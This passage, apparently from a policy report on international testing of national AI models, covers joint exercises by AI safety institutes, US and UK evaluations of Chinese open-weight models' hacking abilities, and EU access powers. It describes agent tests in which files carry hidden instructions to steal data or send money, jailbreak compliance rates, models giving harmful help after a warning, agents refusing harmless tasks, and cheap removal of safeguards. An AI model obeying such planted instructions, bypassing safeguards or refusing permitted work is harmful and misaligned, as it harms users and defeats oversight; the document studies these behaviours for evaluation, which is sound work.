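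Making testing compulsory could remove the dependence on goodwill. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The treaty would require audits of the models, their security and their developers' governance. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that hesitates to admit a single ally's testers is unlikely to sign such a treaty.

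The right to withdraw access largely makes the arrangement tolerable for the owner state. That state carries most of the risk of a leak, so it will want to be able to stop a test that goes wrong. The testers have the most reason to complain, along with other countries that might be exposed to the model and want steady information about it. The owner state also runs a smaller risk, since the ally's experts could be too busy with American models to come back for the next version. It can reduce that risk by having its own staff take part in the tests from the start.

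Britain is also seeking partners besides the United States. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters. She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its test of Mythos, and promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. She denied that the plan would weaken the relationship with the United States.

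With several partners, the institute would depend less on any one government. Its partners might also let it test their own models. If Britain and France each had a model that the other wanted to test, each would risk losing that access by shutting out the other's testers, which is a firmer basis for access than goodwill. But Kendall was talking about sharing lessons, and Reuters mentions no offer to exchange access to models, so reciprocal testing remains an idea.

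### Could a rival be admitted too?

The United States and China show how far two states might cooperate on AI without being allies. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement mentions testing.

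The incident channel could give safety institutes some work without giving them access to the other side's models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones warranted a call. Triolo thought existing safety institutes could provide the channel's technical staff.

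On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither account of the outcome mentions testing, although officials may have discussed it in private.

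An exchange of best practices would be a modest step. Thurnherr would share testing standards with the whole Network by default, but unreleased models with trusted allies at most. Bradley can imagine Britain going somewhat further and warning China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, without letting Chinese testers use the model. Even that may be optimistic for now. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

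## The case for testing together through the Network

Before a state lets a foreign institute test a sensitive model, it needs to know that the testers are competent and that both sides agree on what counts as a failed test. The two sides could find this out by jointly testing a model that neither has to protect. Joint tests might then be a first step towards testing national models, because governments that have agreed on a method and watched each other use it may later trust one another with something more sensitive.

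Joint tests also suit models built for a national language. A British specialist in malicious software can do little with a transcript in Korean, and the Network's institutes have found that automated scoring often misjudges answers in languages other than English. The owner state could supply the language skills, and the foreign institutes could supply the other expertise.

The Network has published three joint exercises. The institutes used open-weight models for nearly all of this work, so they could simply download them.

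### Ten members and a change of name

The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with safety institutes and similar government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Members planned to work towards common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing domestic results "as appropriate". That wording doesn't commit any member to sharing anything in particular, and the statement doesn't mention access to national models.

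In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the present name and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). A government might find it easier to enter its model in a measurement project than to submit it to a body whose name implies a verdict on safety, though the members did not give this as a reason for the new name. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed a first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

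### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, with some input from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They wanted practice in testing together more than information about Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the benchmarks, two of them especially, were probably too easy to show differences between good models.

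On the first benchmark, maths problems for schoolchildren, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples to follow. The American institute measured 96.4 percent correct and Singapore's 89.9 percent, although both had used the same examples. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings, one for how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and one for how long that text could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, and the British score was 94.8 percent.

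The second benchmark includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, to see whether a model will invent an answer. Llama scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. This time the scores differed because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions.

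An owner state would care a good deal about a nine-point gap in a test of dangerous abilities. The developer could complain that a high score came from testers trying unusually hard, while other governments could suspect that the testers hadn't tried hard enough if the score was low. To address this, the institutes reported the range of scores that different prompts produced. They also discussed registering a test's design in advance, which would make it harder to adjust the effort to suit the result.

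The American institute ran the third benchmark in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written all its examples of reasoning in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### February 2025: ten languages and a French model

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the second exercise, and Britain led a cybersecurity part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual tests. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Translating them with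 the other institutes' help produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own open-source testing software. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different set-ups. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the member institutes who knew the language checked its judgements. According to the human reviewers, one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

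The automated scorer and the human reviewers disagreed much more often in some languages than in others.

| Language | Share of answers on which scorer and humans disagreed, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The scorer and the human reviewer usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned possible legal and ethical problems but also explained what state the hair had to be in. The scorer accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every language except English and Cantonese. The Canadian institute, which handled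 Cantonese, left those prompts out, so the Cantonese results are hard to compare with the rest.

Local reviewers also noticed things that a foreign institute could easily miss. Models tend to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would be impolite, so a scorer that looked for a flat "no" would undercount refusals. The Canadian team pointed out that one copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request that was supposed to be improper was harmless there. An owner state's staff would catch such problems sooner than visiting testers. But the published results come from one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers, so differences of a few points mean little.

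For the cybersecurity part, the British institute ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). One was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, which the model attempted ten times each in English and Korean. The other was an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which it also attempted ten times each. The institutes had agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British testing software, so they avoided much of the reconciling they had done in November. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

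Two foreign governments' institutes tested a model from Mistral, a private company that many people regard as Europe's AI champion. Singapore's institute examined the model's safeguards, and Britain's examined its hacking ability. Neither needed permission from Mistral or the French government, because the weights were already public. France still helped both. It gave the British institute a benchmark developed for internal use, and it reviewed the French answers for Singapore. This was the closest the three exercises came to a state cooperating in a foreign test of its own national champion, but France gave up little by helping, since it could not have prevented the testing by refusing.

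### July 2025: agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise was the Network's largest to date, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. It tested agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools. Singapore led the tests on leaked information and fraud, and Britain led those on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader. The United States took no part, though the testers used an American version of Cybench.

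*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on leaks and fraud, which two agents attempted in nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money to a stranger. A third group was risky because the request was vague, for instance when two possible recipients of a message had the same name.

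Human reviewers passed one agent on about 46 percent of the tasks and the other on about 23 percent. These rates are far below those of February, although the models and tasks were different. A fail didn't always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. An owner state would want harmful failures counted separately from the others before it let anyone publish a result.

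Two AI models scored the agents this time. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. UK AISI puts the averages at about 23 and 28 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The scorers were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in February, so good automated scoring in one kind of test doesn't guarantee good scoring in another.

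For the hacking tests, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on a set of 79 mostly easier tasks. Doubling the amount of text the models could read and write in each attempt led to almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. One model did worse when testers made its output more random, but the full report and the British summary disagree about which model it was.

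Nothing in the published accounts of the three exercises indicates that a government had to grant special access to a model. Only the fraud tests raise any doubt, because one of the two agents tested was closed. Seah and colleagues do not name it, but institutes in both Singapore and South Korea ran it, which suggests an ordinary commercial service.

The institutes also became more discreet about results. In 2024 they published Llama's scores under its name. In February 2025 they named the two models in the multilingual tests but did not say which score belonged to which, and in July they named no models. If they treated a sovereign model the same way, its government could join an exercise without risking a public ranking.

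### Who ran the models

A member's role in an exercise can range from leading it to checking translations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) analysed every member's role in the three exercises, alongside twelve African evaluation projects. All ten members took part in each exercise, except the United States, which was absent in July, so there are 29 records of members' roles. The table draws on the paper's coding.

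| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No recorded role | Co-led, ran models | Translated, reviewed |
| Australia | No recorded role | Ran models | Ran models |
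| France | No recorded role | Supplied a benchmark, reviewed | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | No recorded role | Translated, reviewed | Ran models, reviewed |
| EU AI Office | No recorded role | Helped with analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No recorded role | Translated, reviewed | Translated, reviewed |
| Kenya | No recorded role | Reviewed | Wrote tasks, reviewed |

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over design (deciding which harms to test, which tasks to use and how to score them) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers, data, money and access to models). In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models, so they had both. Kenya gained some authority over design in July 2025, when it wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Kenya and Canada are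 the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise.

Joint testing may carry a risk of dependence. An institute that contributes tasks and translations but never runs a model may be no better able to test one on its own afterwards. Kenya has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there appears to be no public record of computers set aside for its evaluations. Since it could have downloaded most of these models, a lack of computing power may matter more than a lack of permission.

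Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents can prove little. "None recorded" means that the reports mention no such role, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Documents also cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada, for example, is a rich country and may have agreed to specialise in languages. The pilot report names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records blank, so the comparison uses 22 roles.

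Some of the same records also suggest that the institutes are becoming more capable. Four institutes ran models in February 2025 and six in July. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office had moved up from supporting roles, and Japan had moved into one. The Korean institute went from reviewing answers to running its own experiments on how a model's size and settings affect its safety. It may already have had the skills, but taking part evidently didn't keep it in a minor role.

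Adan and colleagues also note that automated scoring in July worked worst in the languages of those with the least control over the tests. Kiswahili fits this pattern, as do Telugu and Hindi, since India is not a member. In February, however, scoring worked worst in Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader and ran its own tests. Unequal control over the tests is therefore a weak explanation for the errors, and the paper does not claim that it caused them.

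### From open models to a closed national one

The three exercises are good evidence that institutes can work together on testing methods. The pilot teams showed each other their code, including code that turned out to be faulty, and France lent Britain an internal benchmark. An owner state that had taken part would know which institutes find errors and admit their own.

The owner state would know much less about whether the institutes can keep a secret. For open-weight models, the institutes had no weights to guard and no release date to keep quiet, and they published many of their test materials. The July report lists 70 contributors. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including a university institute and a security laboratory, so an owner state that admitted a government institute might also be admitting its contractors. Thurnherr advised the British and American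 institutes to keep unreleased models away from the Network as a whole, and the size of this group illustrates why. An owner state could more sensibly use joint exercises to choose one or two institutes, then negotiate confidential access with them alone.

Even a long record of working together offers limited protection when governments fall out. The American and British institutes led the pilot together and tested two unreleased models in the same months, yet in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the British. The Network has also slowed down. Adan and colleagues searched until October 2026 and found no published exercise after July 2025.

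The division of labour in these exercises suggests how a joint test of a closed model might work. The owner state would run the model on its own computers, and foreign institutes would write tasks and review the transcripts, much as Kenya did for Singapore. The foreign institutes would not need to hold the weights, but they would have to take the owner state's word that it had run the right model with proper effort. In the pilot, the three institutes found the fault in Singapore's score because they had all run the same test. If Singapore had worked alone, it would probably have reported 89.9 percent and nobody would have questioned it.

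Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise. For open-weight models, this mostly costs money. For a closed sovereign model, it would mean giving access to as many as nine other members, which few owner states would accept. A compromise would be to let one foreign institute repeat a sample of the tests, as Australia and Japan did in February 2025. The institute could do this through query access, and the other members could rely on its check.

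South Korea could try a joint test with little risk, because some of the models in its national competition are open-weight. If the science ministry entered one of them in the next exercise, Korean staff could review the answers while foreign institutes designed and repeated the tests. The model might score poorly, but the ministry would not have to share a secret model.

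## The case for testing without the owner state's consent

A foreign institute can often test a model without the owner state's consent. It can download an open-weight model or use a closed one as an ordinary customer. If its government controls a large market, it can also demand access from any developer that wants to sell there. The owner state may not hear of the test until the results appear.

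The argument for testing without consent is that a model's users, and people who might be attacked with it, need to know what it can do whether or not its owner wants to tell them. Developers often publish little. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 releases from nine large Chinese companies. It found results for 31, only nine of which had them by launch. SemiAnalysis notes that the companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

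Most of the evidence on uninvited testing comes from Chinese open-weight models. Companies built these models, so they aren't clearly sovereign, but they have state support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report hostile to the models, lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing among the things that sustain their developers.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

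President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the American institute, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the institute's report of 30 September 2025 compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

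CAISI has published at least five more assessments since then, one of them with the UK institute.

| Model | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but solved 40% of Cybench hacking tasks against GPT-5's 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models overall |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 8 July 2026 | Level with an American model about 6 months older overall, and one about 4 months older on hacking |
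| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with the UK institute | 23 July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17 September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, about 4 months behind |

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give the date of the last assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The four-month estimate comes from *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times.

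CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of Z.ai's online service, so the company could not watch the test or cut it short. They used the settings that Z.ai recommends and, for the maths problems, a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. They also repeated two of the company's benchmark tests and got matching results, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

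To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* gets a capability level θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fits these levels to the results of dozens of models, then identifies the American model closest in capability to the Chinese one. The lag is the time between their release dates.

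A single estimate of how many months one model trails others can hide large differences between tasks. CAISI (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent of one set of maths problems, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI attributes the difference between its results and DeepSeek's to the choice of benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included two that weren't public, which a developer can't easily train a model to pass.

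CAISI's results also depend on the language of the test. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points CAISI put to it in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English.

### The British study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The UK institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Like CAISI, it tested the models without using the developers' services.

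The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model both did worse on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best hacking models even then. On this test, DeepSeek was therefore further behind than the headline range suggests. The institute gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked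 hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The difference in price between models makes the gap less reassuring. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though repetition may not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

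The UK institute thinks its scores for the open models are slightly too low, because it did not tailor its prompts to them. It also warns that the study does not cover other abilities, such as biology. Two institutes with partly different hacking tests both placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that neither result was an accident.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

If a model's weights are not public, a tester can still open an account. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI had planned to wait for them, but on 23 July it and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment does not explain how the institutes got access to the model. They may have paid for it like any other customer, or Moonshot may have helped.

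Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on that one benchmark. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

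A foreign institute could test some Korean models in the same way, including K-EXAONE 2.5 and Solar Pro 4. The advantage of a customer account over a download is that it gives the tester the service most people use, including any filters the developer has added around the model. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' services may give different results from its own tests, especially on safeguards.

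But the developer can record every question and, as with fine-tuning, learn what the tester knows. It could also change the model during the test or close the account.

Chinese testers depend on customer access more than American ones do, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, still published risk tests of American and Chinese models in July 2025. The Chinese government does not appear to publish a series of reports focused on American models, as CAISI does on Chinese ones.

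### Access as the price of a market

The European Union has the legal power to evaluate foreign AI models. Neither Britain nor the United States has used such a power. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 92, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can evaluate such a model to check whether the provider is obeying the law, if the documents the provider has supplied don't settle the matter. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", the Commission can also investigate the risk itself, in particular after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

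The Commission can ask for access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It does not appear to have published an evaluation under these powers yet.

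This procedure does not require the owner state's consent. If LG AI Research offers its model in Europe, the Commission deals with LG AI Research, and the Korean science ministry has no formal say. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that put its own model on the European market would also be covered, though collecting a fine from a foreign government could be harder.

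The power has wide gaps, however. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The power also does not cover a government model that nobody offers in Europe, whatever the model's purpose. The systemic-risk ground leaves out many smaller national models, because the Act presumes systemic risk only in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the Commission can designate others.

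| Kind of sovereign model | Download | Customer account | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Yes | Usually | Yes, if on the EU market |
| Closed, sold internationally | No | Yes | Yes, if on the EU market |
| Closed, sold only at home | No | Only if foreigners can register | No |
| Kept for ministries or the armed forces | No | No | No |
| Not yet released | No | No | Rarely |

Korea's competition models mostly belong in the first two rows. Its cybersecurity model belongs in the fourth, at least at first. The frontier model, whose ownership is still undecided, could fall in any row.

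A developer can also escape the Commission by staying out of Europe, and it loses little by doing so if it builds mainly for its own government. The EU failed to secure lasting access to Mythos in June 2026, despite the size of its market. The Commission could not yet impose fines then, but it might do no better today with a model that a developer keeps off general sale.

### What uninvited testers miss

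The tests come late. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That would warn users and defenders sooner, but it would not let anyone fix the model before its release, and the testers would have to test less thoroughly. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared within a week and covered much less than the GLM-5.2 report.

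There was time for a foreign institute to test GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There is no public sign that Z.ai asked a foreign institute to help. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic, a competitor, later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of its simulated attempts.

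An uninvited tester that wants a version of the model without safeguards also has to make it. This is cheap with open weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Yet CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place. They probably had little effect on the hacking results, because the model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. They matter more for biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A government therefore cannot learn from the report whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

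### Do these tests serve rivalry?

American officials have made this testing easy to criticize. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The report also covered prices, downloads and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, topics that have more to do with commercial and political competition than with dangerous abilities. In November 2026 the House committee cited NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 in arguing against American companies' growing use of Chinese models.

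Neither Beijing nor the developers appear to have answered CAISI's technical findings. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology on 23 July, the day the Kimi K3 assessment came out (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*), but he was responding to an American accusation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. The Chinese editors who published a translation of the think tank's report called it a product of confrontational thinking and said that such security threats serve to lobby for suppressing China.

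China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. This can be consistent with CAISI's estimate in months, because a model eight months behind may score only three points lower on an easy benchmark, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in maths. Estimates in months also vary. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

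The best defence of the tests is that others can repeat much of the work. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and run the public benchmarks. Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 itself and reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

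Outsiders can check the Chinese models' scores more easily than the gap between Chinese and American models, though. PortBench, where DeepSeek did badly, is private, as are CAISI's tests of safeguards. The public also cannot get the versions of the leading American models that CAISI used in its 2026 tests of ability, which had some safeguards switched off. Even on public tests, a Chinese laboratory could repeat only the Chinese half of the comparison.

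Open methods also don't address the complaint that CAISI chooses which models to test by nationality. CAISI could weaken that complaint by publishing the same kind of report on every leading open-weight model, including American ones. Politicians might still take little notice of the results. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington keep talking as if China were about to win.

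An owner state that dislikes being tested without its consent can restrict access to its models. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, though nothing public connects the idea to foreign testing. If Beijing went ahead, foreign institutes might be unable to download the Chinese models they most want to test or use them through customer accounts.

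## The case for recognising other countries' tests or inviting peer review

If a state closes its model to foreign testers, other governments still have reason to ask whether the model is dangerous, and they could ask for evidence instead of access. No government is publicly known to have assessed a sovereign model this way, so the case for doing so rests on proposals and on arrangements for software, chemicals, nuclear sites, medicines and money laundering.

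Suppose Japan and South Korea each had a closed national model. Under mutual recognition, each country's institute would test its own country's model, and each government would accept the other's results. In a peer review, Japanese experts would visit the Korean institute, read its test plans and interview its staff, perhaps without sending the model a question. Reliance can be one-way. A third country with no institute could read Japan's report on the Japanese model and decide for itself whether its hospitals should use it. It would not be committed to agreeing with Japan, and Japan would not have to accept anything in return.

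This leaves much of the work to a government that may want its own model to do well. Hans Blix saw the same problem when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He compared its inspections to an elevator company's, and doubted that people would trust a sign saying that "the owner of the house has inspected it". Any arrangement that keeps foreigners away from the model therefore needs some other check on the testers.

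### Certifying states instead of companies

Blix's remark appears in the most detailed proposal for such a check, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. The organization's auditors would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them, and probably also whether its regulatory system achieved a defined set of results.

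The standards might require each country to license the training of models above 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The computing threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would cover more national models. A company would have to give its regulator details of a model before training it, and the company or a third party would evaluate the risks. A Korean developer would answer to the Korean regulator, which would answer to the international body. Trager and colleagues prefer this division partly because international inspectors with deep access to the leading companies might take those companies' methods with them.

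Certified states would enforce the standards through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. For many owner states, the ban on goods would hurt more than a ban on the model. South Korea may never sell much access to a national model abroad, but it exports cars, ships and electronics, and its manufacturers increasingly use AI to make them. The chip restrictions could stop Korea's planned frontier model outright, since it depends on Nvidia processors.

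To be certified, a state might also have to put these restrictions into its own law. A country that broke the agreement would then be punished by default, and governments would need political will to lift the punishment rather than to impose it. The proposal cites a study of international treaties that found those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the restrictions would become much less effective.

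Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcement through access to chips alone. An international agency, which could grow out of the Network, would certify national regimes, and states without a certificate could not import the most advanced processors. Belfield assumes that the best models will continue to need huge concentrations of computing power, and accepts that the scheme would be less attractive if they did not. The scheme would also put little pressure on a state that could make good enough chips at home.

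Neither plan fits sovereign models perfectly. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. South Korea's cybersecurity model may or may not fall under that exclusion. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), similar exemptions for defence and national security are common across the countries it studied, and governments often regulate those areas through unpublished documents.

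The jurisdictional approach also works best if the regulator and the developer are separate. A science ministry that pays for a model, announces it as a national achievement and supervises its testing has a stake in the result. International auditors would need to know whether the testers could report a failure without the ministry's approval. The proposal is mostly about private companies and doesn't deal with this case.

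### What governments have agreed so far

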